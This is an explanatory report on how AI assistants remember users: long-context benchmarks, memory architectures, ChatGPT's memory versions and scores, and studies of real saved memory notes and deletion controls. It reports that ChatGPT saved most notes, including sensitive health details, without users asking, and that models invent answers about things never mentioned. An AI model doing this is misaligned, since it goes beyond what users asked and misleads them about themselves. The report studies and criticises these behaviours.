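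Questions about a whole collection of documents are also hard. In *CorpusQA* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 80.2 at 128,000 tokens to 50.7 at a million, which was still by far the best result at that length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that several leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did quite well on long texts but scored much worse as the questions got harder. Longer texts seem to lower scores more when the questions are harder.

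The position of the evidence also matters. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that picks from a fixed set of options. All three made the least use of evidence near the middle of the text, even though the texts were no longer than 16,000 tokens. If a lifelong record ran in order from birth, events from the user's middle age would be near the middle.

For a personal assistant, the most worrying mistakes are about things that never happened. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) asked models about people and things that did not appear in the documents. When the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the share of these questions for which GLM 4.5 Air made up an answer rose from 3.4% to 12.4%, and Llama 3.3 70B's share rose from 41.7% to 53.9%. Most of the 26 models got worse, though at least one did not. If a user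 asks "which hotel did I say I liked in Lisbon?" but never mentioned one, a longer record appears to make the model more likely to name one anyway.

Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, have the same problem. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), most models completed more than 70% of tasks when the description of their surroundings was 8,000 tokens long, but their success rate fell quickly as the description grew.

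Most of these results come from models that are several versions old, and the newest models probably do better. The small loss for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a steep fall isn't inevitable. But these tests stop at a million tokens, which is less than two months of someone's speech.

### Attending to less of the text

The most developed way around the limit is sparse attention, in which the model compares each new token with a small selection of the earlier ones. The difficulty is making that selection without much computation. DeepSeek-V3.2 attends to only 2,048 earlier tokens at a time, but to choose them it first has to give every earlier token a quick score. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Sparse Attention* that most methods have this problem. Their method arranges the cache as a tree, with a short summary of the contents of each branch, so the model can skip whole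 branches. Doubling the length of the text adds only about one more step to the search. At 524,000 tokens on a single H200, this made reading 3.2 times faster and writing 3.8 times faster than ordinary attention, and the method remained faster up to 2 million tokens.

Subquadratic has gone further with a commercial model, Savant. *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that the model's attention needs 575 times less computation than ordinary attention at 4 million tokens. Savant starts to answer after 10 seconds with a million tokens and after 45 seconds with 4 million, so the delay grows roughly in proportion to the length. With ordinary attention, it would grow with the square of the length. If that pace held, Savant would need about 1.8 hours to read a lifetime of speech and about 130 days to read a trillion tokens. Subquadratic's *Efficiency is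 Intelligence* lists a price of $0.10 per million tokens, so filling the 4-million-token window costs 40 cents.

Savant also scored 92.6% at 4 million tokens on RULER, a set of 13 tasks that include tracing a variable through a text and counting how often words occur. This is the strongest evidence so far that accuracy can stay high beyond a million tokens, though the tasks are artificial and much tidier than a person's messages. The company's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) reports that an earlier model was nearly perfect at 12 million tokens on an easier test, finding a single hidden fact.

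Chen and colleagues reached 100 million tokens with a method called Memory Sparse Attention. It divides the memory into documents and each document into chunks, then compresses each chunk's cache entries by averaging them. To answer a question, the model scores the chunks, selects the documents with the best matches, and loads their compressed entries next to the question. This closely resembles retrieval, but the model learns to search as part of its own training, using its internal representation of the text, so the search can improve along with the answers. On a large set of real web search questions, accuracy fell by less than 9% between 16,000 and 100 million tokens.

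The researchers trained the model on texts of only 64,000 tokens. It can handle far longer ones because it numbers the positions in each document from zero, so adding documents doesn't produce position numbers that were absent from its training. This numbering may be awkward for a personal record. If the allergy is in one document and the doctor's correction is in another, their positions don't show which came first, and the model would have to rely on dates in the text.

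0GM-2.0 uses a larger version of this method, with 35 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) instead of 4 billion. On MuSiQue, where each question requires two to four separate facts, its score rose from 2.69 out of 5 to 4.48, Riley reports. Some of that gain may come from using a bigger model. 0G Labs also compared it with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, and it beat all three on seven of ten tests. Those three models used retrieval, so this is good evidence that a trained memory can beat retrieval, but weaker evidence of how either would compare with a model that could attend to everything at once.

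*MemOnce* (2026) is designed to save time by searching a compressed memory once and sharing the result among all the model's layers, while other designs repeat the search in each layer. The search and loading take 64 milliseconds, over 17 times faster than ordinary retrieval systems. So far this has been shown only in models of up to a billion parameters.

### Searching the input, or changing while reading

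Another approach gives the model tools instead of changing how its attention works. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab stored a long text outside the window and let the model write short programs to look through it. The model could search for a word, read a section, or hand a section to another copy of itself and collect the answer. This worked on inputs up to a hundred times longer than the model's window. It suits the question about headaches because a program can go through every month in turn and doesn't stop after ten matches. Subquadratic, which sells the alternative, points out that going over the text repeatedly is slow and expensive, and that the model can still miss something.

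Google researchers have tried a more radical design. In *Titans*, published at the turn of 2025, Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni use a small neural network as the memory and keep updating its weights while the model is running. The worse the network predicts a piece of text, the more its weights change, while older material gradually fades. The researchers reported better accuracy than comparable models at finding hidden facts in texts of more than 2 million tokens.

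Behrouz and colleagues at Google extended the idea in November 2025 with what they call nested learning. They treat a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds, so that some change every few words and others only rarely. Their test model, Hope, handled long texts better than similar designs, but it had only around a billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards.

These designs avoid the growing cache because their memory stays the same size however much the model reads, but that also means they can't keep everything. Chen and colleagues classify Titans as unable to hold a lifetime of information, with medium precision and a tendency to forget. A remark about cashews in the middle of a chat about a menu might not be surprising enough to change the memory much. Even if it were, in June the model might remember to avoid cashews but not when the user mentioned them or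 in what words.

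## How ChatGPT's memory works and how accurate it is

ChatGPT stores its memory as text outside the model, so the memory's accuracy depends on what the system saves about a user and what it later adds to the context window. OpenAI has changed both considerably since 2024. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of the newest version, repeatedly uses the example of a user's July trip to Singapore. The way each version handles that trip shows how the system has changed.

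### One trip in three versions of memory

OpenAI released saved memories to users in April 2024, after a test that began in February. A user could type "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", and ChatGPT would add a short note to its list during the conversation. If the user only asked what to pack for Singapore, ChatGPT might not save a note, because it relied on strong cues to decide when to save one.

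In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI told users they could let ChatGPT "pick up details itself". In its example, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish, and the birthday card for her later features a jellyfish in a party hat. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* therefore goes too far when it reports that the memory feature saved only what users explicitly told it to save.

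The notes also went out of date. "Is traveling to Singapore in July", written in May, is wrong by September, and because it gives no year, it becomes misleading again the following spring. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* reports that OpenAI acknowledged that saved memories could also contradict one another, and gave "I'm training for a marathon" as an example of such a note. If a later note said that the user had given up running, an assistant that used only the first might still suggest a ten-mile run.

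On 10 April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations in addition to the list. This was the first version of dreaming, which gathered what OpenAI then called "insights" from the chats. A chat about packing could now be enough for ChatGPT to remember the trip. In June 2025 free users got a lighter version with only short-term continuity between chats. OpenAI kept the list in use because dreaming was not yet good enough to work alone.

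OpenAI released Dreaming V3 on 4 June 2026, first to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States. It replaces the list, although users can switch back. The Decoder describes the new memory as a prose profile, sorted under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. Dreaming keeps revising the profile, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" when the trip ends.

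OpenAI illustrates the benefit of up-to-date memory with a user who has come home from a trip to Singapore and wants take-out "tonight". With stale memory, ChatGPT assumes the user is still in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on Sunday morning, and suggests McDonald's, which delivers there around the clock. With up-to-date memory, it suggests restaurants near the user's home in Portola Valley, California, where it is still Saturday. Gangwar (2026) explains in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that the older system would remember the trip but was unlikely to understand when it had ended.

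OpenAI published the example a month before July 2026, so the rewritten sentence illustrates what the system is meant to do, not something it had already done. The example also doesn't explain how ChatGPT would know that the trip took place. If the user cancelled by phone in June and never mentioned it in a chat, a system that relies only on the date would still write that they went, replacing a note that was merely out of date with a false one.

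### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI has explained what dreaming produces but has said very little about how it works. It has not said how often the process runs, which model does the writing, or how it chooses between two chats that contradict each other. The name V3 suggests there were versions between it and the first, which OpenAI labels V0, but the company has not described them.

OpenAI also hasn't said whether dreaming goes back to the original chats each time or edits its own previous summary. This could matter a lot for accuracy. Editing the summary would tend to preserve mistakes that rereading the chats might correct, because the system would no longer have the original wording to check against.

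The size of the memory is unclear too. OpenAI doubled the memory capacity of Plus and Pro accounts in June without giving a figure. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, there is no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can reference through chat history, so the doubled capacity is presumably that of the summary that dreaming produces.

ChatGPT searches the user's history only when context from it seems likely to improve the answer, so a fact can go unused even if a search would have found it. For example, a request for a korma recipe doesn't look like a question about the past, so ChatGPT may not search for anything in the user's history that matters to the recipe.

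### Four ways to get a memory wrong

Altman's word was "perfect", and a memory can fall short of that in at least four ways:

- A fact is missing. The user mentioned it, but ChatGPT answers as if they hadn't.
- A fact is outdated. It was true when the user said it but has since changed.
- A fact is false. It was never true of this user.
- A fact is true but doesn't belong. ChatGPT brings it into an answer where it is unhelpful or unwelcome.

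A memory system that saves more information will miss less, but it will also store more false statements and more true ones that it could misuse.

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT in January that they are vegetarian, then starts eating fish in May and mentions it only indirectly, by asking how long to grill salmon. If ChatGPT keeps the January note, its dinner suggestions will needlessly leave out fish. If it infers that the user is no longer vegetarian at all, it may suggest a steak, having replaced an outdated memory with a false one. And if the salmon was for a guest, any update would be wrong. Unlike the Singapore trip, which had a date after which the system could revise the memory, a diet can change at any time, and ChatGPT has to infer the change from a question about cooking times.

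The old fact is still useful. If the user asks in June for "that lentil thing I was making in the winter", it helps to know that they were vegetarian then. A good memory would record that the user was vegetarian until about May and now eats fish, instead of replacing the old fact with the new one.

Questions asked on someone else's behalf are harder to handle. Suppose a user has a friend with celiac disease coming to visit and asks which ramen broths are safe for someone with the condition. If the user doesn't mention the friend, dreaming might falsely record that the user has celiac disease, which could keep ordinary flour out of their recipes for months. Even if the user mentions the friend and dreaming records the fact correctly, ChatGPT could still misuse it, perhaps by suggesting gluten-free flour for a cake the friend will never eat. Storing nothing avoids both problems, but then ChatGPT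 won't have the fact when the friend visits again.

Jokes can also become false memories. For example, a user who has spent forty minutes fighting with a spreadsheet might type, "That's it, I'm quitting in June to raise goats in Wales." This is clearly a joke in the context of the whole chat, but a derived memory such as "plans to leave their job in June to farm goats" omits that context. If dreaming then updates the memory once June has passed, as with the Singapore trip, by July it could become "has left their job." The user would notice the mistake if ChatGPT asked about the goats, but might not if it answered a question about a mortgage on the assumption that they had no salary.

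It isn't always clear whether ChatGPT should use an accurate memory in a response. In the travel plan that OpenAI presents as a success, ChatGPT lists Singapore's hawker centers last among its five recommendations because the user dislikes cramped solo seating. These open-air food courts are among the city's main attractions. Some travelers would appreciate the adjustment, but others would still want at least one meal there.

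### OpenAI's own scores

OpenAI compared its three versions of memory on three tests. The first measures whether ChatGPT can recall facts about the user and apply them correctly. In OpenAI's example, a diver asks what they need to buy to use automatic flash metering with "my underwater photography setup". ChatGPT gives a general checklist without memory, but with memory it names the diver's camera, housing and flashes, and recommends a particular trigger that fits them.

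The second test measures whether ChatGPT follows a user's preferences, such as by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. OpenAI counts instructions like "don't bring up Stan again" as preferences, along with facts that imply a preference, such as living near San Francisco, which implies wanting local suggestions. The third test uses questions whose right answer changes over time, as with the take-out order.

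The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's score for factual recall rose from 41.5% with saved memories in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% with Dreaming V3. Its score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and its score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. The Decoder doesn't date the 31.4%, but it is almost certainly from 2024. If it were from 2025, the score for following preferences would have gained 40 points in a year, yet The Decoder calls the 23-point gain in staying current the biggest.

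These are large improvements, and they still leave ChatGPT failing about one recall question in six and one time-sensitive question in four. The failures add up when an answer depends on several facts. If ChatGPT recalled each fact 82.8% of the time, independently of the others, it would get three out of three right only 57% of the time. (OpenAI's questions may already require more than one fact each, in which case the real figure would be higher.)

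The tests mostly cover missing and outdated facts. Every question in the recall test requires a fact about the user, so the test doesn't measure how often ChatGPT brings up facts where they don't belong. OpenAI has not reported how often ChatGPT attributes things to users that were never true of them. ChatGPT could keep the joke about goats in its memory of a user without any change to the three scores.

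OpenAI has also not published the questions, how many there were, how long the chat histories were, or how it judged the answers. It hasn't said whether the same language model answered in all three years. If a newer model answered in 2026, some of the improvement may have come from the model rather than the memory.

The scores are for Plus and Pro accounts. OpenAI could extend dreaming to free users because it cut the computing needed to serve them to about a fifth. *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) singles out free users, who probably did gain the most because they previously had only the lighter version. But OpenAI says only that the free version meets its "quality bar", which doesn't establish that it recalls 82.8% of facts.

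### LongMemEval

One of the most widely used memory tests from researchers outside OpenAI is *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Its 500 questions cover five abilities: recalling a detail, combining details from several chats, noticing that a fact has changed, reasoning about dates, and declining to answer when the user never gave the information.

To build the test, the researchers started with 164 kinds of personal information, such as a user's belongings and life events. A language model wrote background stories about imaginary users and proposed questions, which human experts then filtered and rewrote. The experts broke each answer into the statements needed to work it out. Language models then wrote a separate chat around each statement, in which the user reveals it only in passing. For example, the user might ask for help with car insurance rather than say "I bought a new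 car last month". After people edited these chats, the researchers scattered them among unrelated ones to form a chat history. The standard history has about 115,000 tokens, and a longer version has about 1.5 million.

In August 2024 the team tried a much easier version on ChatGPT. They picked 97 questions, typed in only three to six chats for each, then asked the question in a new chat. ChatGPT answered 58% correctly with GPT-4o and 71% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o got 92% when the researchers gave it the full text of the chats, so most of the errors came from what ChatGPT had saved to memory. Wu and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the conversations went on. Coze, a rival assistant, scored 33% at best and often failed to record facts that users had revealed indirectly.

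Giving the model the whole chat history worked much less well when the history was longer. On the standard version of the test, GPT-4o scored 60.6% when it read the whole history and 87.0% when it read only the chats containing the answer. This fits the known pattern that accuracy falls as the context window fills.

The car insurance example shows a weakness in this kind of test. In LongMemEval, the person who asks about insurance does own the car, so a system scores better if it assumes that people ask on their own behalf. In the ramen example, the same assumption leads to the false conclusion that the user has celiac disease. A system could raise its score by drawing such conclusions more freely, yet become less reliable for people who often ask questions for friends, patients or clients.

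### BEAM

The unrelated chats in LongMemEval also make the relevant ones easier to pick out. Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, tried to avoid this with BEAM, a set of 100 conversations that each follow one imaginary user through a continuous story. A language model invents the user's job, personality, family and friends, and a timeline of events, then turns these into a detailed plan. Other steps generate the user's messages and the assistant's replies. The conversations range from about 100,000 to 10 million tokens. The longest need ten connected plans because one can't supply enough story.

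Each conversation comes with 20 questions, two for each of ten abilities. The abilities include most of those in LongMemEval, plus others such as putting events in order and dealing with contradictions. People checked the questions and broke each ideal answer into separate points. A language model then gives an answer full, half or no credit for each point.

The first scores were low. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that accepts a million tokens, averaged 24% on the shortest conversations and 19% at a million tokens when it read the text directly. The researchers' system, LIGHT, finds relevant passages in the conversation and gives them to the model with the latest messages and a running set of notes. It usually did better, but its best average with any model and at any length was 36%.

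Contradictions were by far the hardest. No combination of model and method scored above 5.3% on them at any length. They require a system to notice that two widely separated statements conflict and then reconcile them. The vegetarian who asks about salmon presents a similar problem, except that there may be no conflict.

BEAM adds to the evidence that a longer record encourages false answers. Llama 4 Maverick correctly declined only 20% of the questions that had no answer in the text when it read the shortest conversations in full, compared with 80% when it saw just five retrieved passages. With less text, it was apparently less likely to build an answer from irrelevant material. Gemini 2.0 Flash did equally well either way, so this is not true of every model.

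These models were small or fairly old even in 2025, so their low averages are weak evidence of what the best systems can do now. The gap between contradictions and everything else is more informative because it appeared in all four models.

### Results and newer tests from 2026

Scores on LongMemEval have risen a lot. *Beyond Recall* (2026) put the published range for memory systems at 68% to 85% in May. By October, *MemStrata* (2026) reported 95%, using its own "source-aware" grading and a model small enough to run on a user's computer. That score can't show whether such a system remembers better than ChatGPT, which scored 82.8%, because the two figures come from different questions, histories and graders.

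The longer version of LongMemEval is a better test of a record that grows for years. *MemStrata* searches the history and gives the model at most 24,000 tokens from it, which is about 22% of a standard history but only 1.6% of a long one. On a sample of the long histories, the full system did only slightly better than a simpler search. It answered nine questions that the simpler search missed and missed six that the simpler search answered, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

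Developers also become familiar with the tests. BEAM has 700 questions at a million tokens, and MemStrata's developers had used 400 of them in earlier experiments before testing the system on the other 300. They acknowledge that this was not a clean test. This can happen with any public benchmark, so high scores achieved long after a benchmark's release deserve somewhat less trust.

LongMemEval leaves out much of what Altman described. *Beyond Recall* points out that the answer to every LongMemEval question is stated outright in the conversation. A system could get all 500 right without picking up any of the small preferences that, in Altman's forecast, users would never think to mention. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) therefore pairs LongMemEval with PersonaMem, which tests whether an assistant can use what it has learned about someone, for example to suggest new activities they might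 like. The relevant remarks in PersonaMem are few and mixed in with unrelated topics.

*RealCompanion* (2026) uses real conversations that people had over long periods, and criticizes older tests for using machine-written chats and questions that researchers made up. The second criticism may be the more serious. A question like "what camera do I own?" makes it obvious that the assistant should search its memory, but most questions in ordinary use don't. ChatGPT has to decide whether to search its memory when someone asks for a korma recipe, and whether a friend's celiac disease is relevant to a birthday cake. A test made only of questions about the past can't measure how well it makes those decisions.

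### Should a good memory forget?

If remembering more gives an assistant more chances to make mistakes, it might do better to forget some of what it hears. Psychologists have long made a similar argument about people. In 1991 John Anderson and Lael Schooler found that the longer a word had been absent from New York Times headlines, the less likely it was to appear the next day. The decline had much the same shape as human forgetting. On this view, people tend to forget what they are least likely to need. The neuroscientists Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argued in 2017 that forgetting also improves decisions, because it weakens outdated information and keeps people from relying too much on the details of single events.

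Chatbots seem to have trouble with outdated information. In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) built a test called Memora from conversations that span weeks or months, with a score that takes off points for using facts that no longer hold. The four language models and six memory systems they tested often reused invalid memories, and the memory systems did only marginally better than the plain models. Most tests would miss some of these failures because they check only whether an answer contains the right fact, not whether it also relies on a wrong one.

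Retrieving more material can also make answers worse, even when none of it is out of date. Tavakoli and colleagues found that LIGHT improved as they raised the number of retrieved passages from five to 15, then got slightly worse at 20, probably because the extra passages were mostly irrelevant.

All this shows that a model should not have old or irrelevant material in its context window when it answers, though not that the system should delete that material. People can't easily keep a memory and leave it out of their thinking, but software can keep a sentence on disk for decades without ever placing it in the context window. Instead of forgetting, the system can therefore keep the full record and get better at choosing from it.

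*Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this reply. It compares six systems that write their own memories, as summaries, extracted facts or linked notes, with a plain search of the original messages. The same language model, Qwen3-30B, wrote the memories and answered the questions in every case. On LongMemEval, the best plain search scored 78.0% and the best memory-writing system scored 64.0%. The gap was much smaller on BEAM's shortest conversations, where the scores were 56.2% and 53.9%.

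With an older, weaker search model, the plain method scored 63.2% on LongMemEval, just below the best memory-writing system. A better search model raised its score by 14.8 points. A developer who compared a new memory system only with the plain method using the weaker search model could have concluded that writing memories helped.

To test whether the plain search won only because it had a better search model than some of the other systems, Zhou and colleagues gave all the systems the same eight search methods in turn, with eight different limits on how much text the model could see. Searching the original messages still came out ahead overall. When they gave the model the right memories directly, without a search, some systems still failed, which means the information had been lost when the summaries were written. Other systems had kept the information, but their searches missed it. Writing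 the memories sometimes took hours for a single conversation.

Having the model read the history directly in its context window worked much worse than either approach, scoring 22.2% on LongMemEval and 24.4% on BEAM. The researchers cut each history to its latest 100,000 tokens, which may have removed some of the answers, but that can't explain most of a 56-point gap. The advantage of the full record came from selecting a few passages from it.

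With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the best search of the original messages correctly answered 64 of the 72 LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed, and the best memory-writing system answered 57. The gap was larger than for any other kind of question in the benchmark. This is the most surprising result, because one would expect forgetting to help most with these questions. Evidently, a system does not have to delete the old fact to get the new one right. The memory-writing systems did better at declining unanswerable questions, but by only two questions out of 30.

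This is strong evidence that an assistant doesn't need to summarize a life to remember it well, but weaker evidence about a record that covers decades, because the histories were no longer than about 115,000 tokens. The memory-writing systems might also have done better with a stronger model writing their summaries. Selection also becomes harder in the cases that matter most. A search for what the user eats will find "I'm vegetarian" more easily than a question about grilling salmon, because the first states the fact and the second only hints at it. If the search returns only the first, the model will be as wrong as if it had an outdated summary.

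Notes can help with this if they supplement the original words instead of replacing them. Wu and colleagues found that reducing chats to separate facts lowered overall accuracy because it lost too much information. But adding those facts to the search index, so that a match led back to the original exchange, improved accuracy by 5.4% over searching the exchanges alone. LIGHT similarly searches short summaries but gives the model the original passages. At 10 million tokens, its scores fell when the researchers removed either the search or the running notes. In the vegetarian's case, a note such as "seems to eat fish since May" could lead to the salmon question, and the model could check whether the fish was for a guest.

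ChatGPT has the data such a system needs, since it normally keeps chats unless the user deletes them. OpenAI hasn't published how often ChatGPT consults them or how often it relies on the summary. The joke about the goats should do much less harm if ChatGPT rereads the conversation before giving mortgage advice.

ChatGPT may need to remember something in order to follow a request to forget it. If a user says "don't bring up Stan again", ChatGPT has to keep some record of Stan to obey. If it erased every trace of him, including the instruction, it could bring him up again the next time it saw an old email that mentioned him.

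## What the system infers about a user, and what the user can see or delete

A user who types "don't bring up Stan again" knows that ChatGPT has stored something about Stan. Most stored memories are easier to miss because the system writes them itself, usually without a request. Some of these derived memories only repeat what the user said, as when "I'm allergic to cashews" becomes "is allergic to cashews", while others are conclusions. When one person asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true, though the person might have been choosing music for a friend's party.

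People know what they said, so they can easily check a note that repeats it. But they may not know what ChatGPT inferred about them, or which remark led to the inference.

### A study of 2,050 notes

The Nirvana note comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), in which Dash, Wu and colleagues analyzed 2,050 memory entries from real ChatGPT accounts. They got the entries through EU data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues recruited 300 regular users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations with it. The users requested their data from OpenAI and received $5 for donating their conversations. Dash and colleagues used the files of 80 of these people, 65 of whom had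 memory entries. Nearly three quarters of the 80 were men, and almost all were in Europe or the United States.

ChatGPT saved each note with an internal tool named bio, which left the words "model set context updated" in the user's file. The researchers searched for those words and traced each note back to the message that triggered it. This method finds only saved memories, not what dreaming wrote in the background. Data collection ended in January 2026, months before Dreaming V3 replaced the list, so the results describe the older system.

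ChatGPT created 96% of the notes without a request. The researchers got this figure by searching the users' messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", which they found for only 84 notes. The search could miss a request like "from now on, call me Sam", and its words were all English, though 30 of the 65 users wrote mostly in other languages. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports almost the same result for 7,051 notes belonging to 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Zaman and Hoque searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for misspellings, and found none for 95% of the notes.

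In January 2026, OpenAI told users on its main memory page that ChatGPT might save useful details without their asking. But its help article *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* still describes saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". Both studies found that users had explicitly asked for fewer than one in twenty of their saved memories.

### What the notes contained

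Dash and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the notes by content. It found personal data, as EU law defines it, in 28% of them. That figure is almost certainly too low, because the law covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which includes nearly every note in a named user's account, even the one about Nirvana. GPT-4o seems to have looked for identifying details such as names and jobs. When two of the researchers labeled 100 notes by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74%.

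Seven percent of the notes contained data that the law protects more strictly, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin. More than half the participants had at least one such note, and 35% had one about their health. In January, OpenAI was telling users that it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless they asked. Even if all 84 requests had been for sensitive notes, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 others without being asked. OpenAI now warns that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT".

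The researchers also found psychological insights in 52% of the notes, though most were less intrusive than that term suggests. They counted any note that mentioned a mental state, and 73% of these recorded a desire, which could be as ordinary as a preference or a goal. Only 14%, or about 150 notes, recorded an emotion. Some notes were still intimate. One recorded that the user "has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family", and another that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because money was short and their doctors were hard to reach.

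It is harder to tell how many of the notes were conclusions the system drew. Dash and colleagues report that 84% were directly grounded in what users had said, but that figure is the average share of a note's words that appeared somewhere in the user's history. "User has celiac disease" would score well if the user had written that a friend has celiac disease. The history also included earlier notes, so a mistaken note could make a later one look grounded.

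Their other, more useful measure was whether each note followed from the user's messages. GPT-4o rated 77% of the notes as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported, so nearly a quarter went beyond what the user had said. Some of the unsupported notes may have been correct, because ChatGPT had taken them from uploaded files that GPT-4o wasn't given. Others were odd. When one user asked ChatGPT to give someone, apparently a fictional character, a more interesting job, it made the character creative director of a sustainable fashion brand and saved that as a memory.

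The sample was a small group of fairly heavy users, and the paper includes no response from OpenAI. It also can't show directly what dreaming collects. But the researchers trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking, then had them write a note for every message. Originally, only about one message in eleven had produced a note. The share of notes with personal data rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%, and the share with psychological content rose from 52% to between 55% and 59%. Dreaming doesn't work this way, but a system could collect a much larger amount of sensitive information just by drawing on all of a user's chats.

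### The controls, one by one

With the new memory, users now see a memory summary by default instead of a list of notes. They can correct it by typing into a text field or highlighting a passage. OpenAI describes the summary as a high-level view that may omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or drawn from sources it doesn't display individually. ChatGPT may therefore still have information stored about a user's divorce even if the summary doesn't mention it. The user can ask ChatGPT what it remembers, but OpenAI doesn't promise a complete answer there either.

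Zaman and Hoque report that, as far as they could tell, the files that users can export no longer contain memory entries. If they are right, researchers can't use these files to repeat either study on the new memory.

Memory sources appear below some answers and list the past chats, notes, files or emails that contributed. If ChatGPT recommends gluten-free flour for a cake, the sources might include a chat about the user's friend with celiac disease. The user could then delete that chat or mark it as not relevant. OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped an answer. The list also appears only after ChatGPT has used a memory, so users can't rely on it to find a mistake before it affects an answer.

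Users can also tell ChatGPT in a chat that something it remembers is wrong or out of date. Selecting "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a subject, but it doesn't delete the original chat, file or email.

A temporary chat creates no memories unless the user saves it. Before sending the first message, the user chooses whether ChatGPT can use existing memories, and can't change this later. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. A temporary chat is the most dependable control for a sensitive subject, but the user has to anticipate the subject, which is hard when a conversation that ends with a diagnosis begins with a question about a headache.

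Dash and colleagues instead tried to prevent sensitive memories by having a model reword messages before the user sends them. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They tested this on about 36 messages and judged that nearly all the reworded versions revealed less about the user, and that around 90% still got a useful answer. However, the user loses any help that depends on ChatGPT knowing that they are the one trying to quit.

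Switching memory off stops ChatGPT from using it to personalize answers, but leaves past chats in place. If the user turns memory on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats. The "Delete and turn off memory" option also deletes the information "shown in the summary". OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to details that the summary left out. For accounts with a separate chat history setting, turning that setting off schedules whatever ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. Even with memory off, OpenAI may use limited context from earlier conversations for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

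### What survives a deleted chat or a disconnected app

A deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* allows up to 30 days for permanent deletion. OpenAI may keep a chat longer if it has already removed identifying details and separated the chat from the account, or if it has security or legal reasons, such as a court order.

A saved memory made from a chat can remain after the user deletes the chat, because OpenAI stores it separately. An uploaded file can also remain if ChatGPT has saved it to the user's Library. The user has to delete each of these as well, and OpenAI may keep a log of a deleted saved memory for up to 30 days.

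Disconnecting an app such as Gmail stops future access but does not automatically delete chats, saved files, the memory summary or saved memories, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. The page gives no general deadline for deleting data ChatGPT has already taken from a disconnected app. For Google apps, OpenAI treats any data in a conversation as part of that conversation, so it keeps the data until the user deletes the chat and for up to 30 days afterward. If a user disconnects Gmail but keeps a chat that quotes one of their emails, the quotation could still be there in ten years.

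An ordinary Google connection doesn't give ChatGPT a copy of the user's whole inbox or automatically create a stored index of their data. OpenAI no longer offers individual users the syncing that created one. A company's administrator can still index a shared Google Drive, and that index remains when one employee disconnects.

### Deleting a diagnosis

Suppose a user uploads a letter in which her neurologist mentions "possible multiple sclerosis" and recommends more tests. She asks ChatGPT what this means, and the system stores "has multiple sclerosis". A week later she deletes the chat.

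If she uses the old list of saved memories, the note stays until she deletes it separately. With the new memory, OpenAI tells users to remove information from both the summary and the chat, and warns that changes can take time to spread. It doesn't say whether deleting only the chat would eventually remove the conclusion, or how long that would take.

The note leaves out the doctor's word "possible", and she may have made that mistake harder to find by deleting the chat first. Unless the letter is still in her Library, ChatGPT no longer has the original wording, and she can't use the memory sources to get back to it. She would have done better to correct or delete the memory before deleting the chat.

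The diagnosis can also come back. Dreaming could infer it again if she once asked in another chat for exercises that are safe with multiple sclerosis, or if she connected a Gmail account that contains emails from the clinic. To remove the diagnosis fully, she has to check every place OpenAI lists: the summary, any saved memories, all her regular and archived chats, her Library and her connected apps. Even then she can't confirm that it worked, because the summary isn't complete. It might leave out a diagnosis as unsuitable, though OpenAI hasn't said what it considers unsuitable.

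Zaman and Hoque argue that ChatGPT's memory tends to turn passing symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits. Some of their examples support this, such as a note that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough", which reads like a lasting condition. (They changed identifying details in the published examples.) But their totals don't show that memory favors such material, because they rated the same share of notes and chats, 3.6%, as a high or extreme privacy risk.

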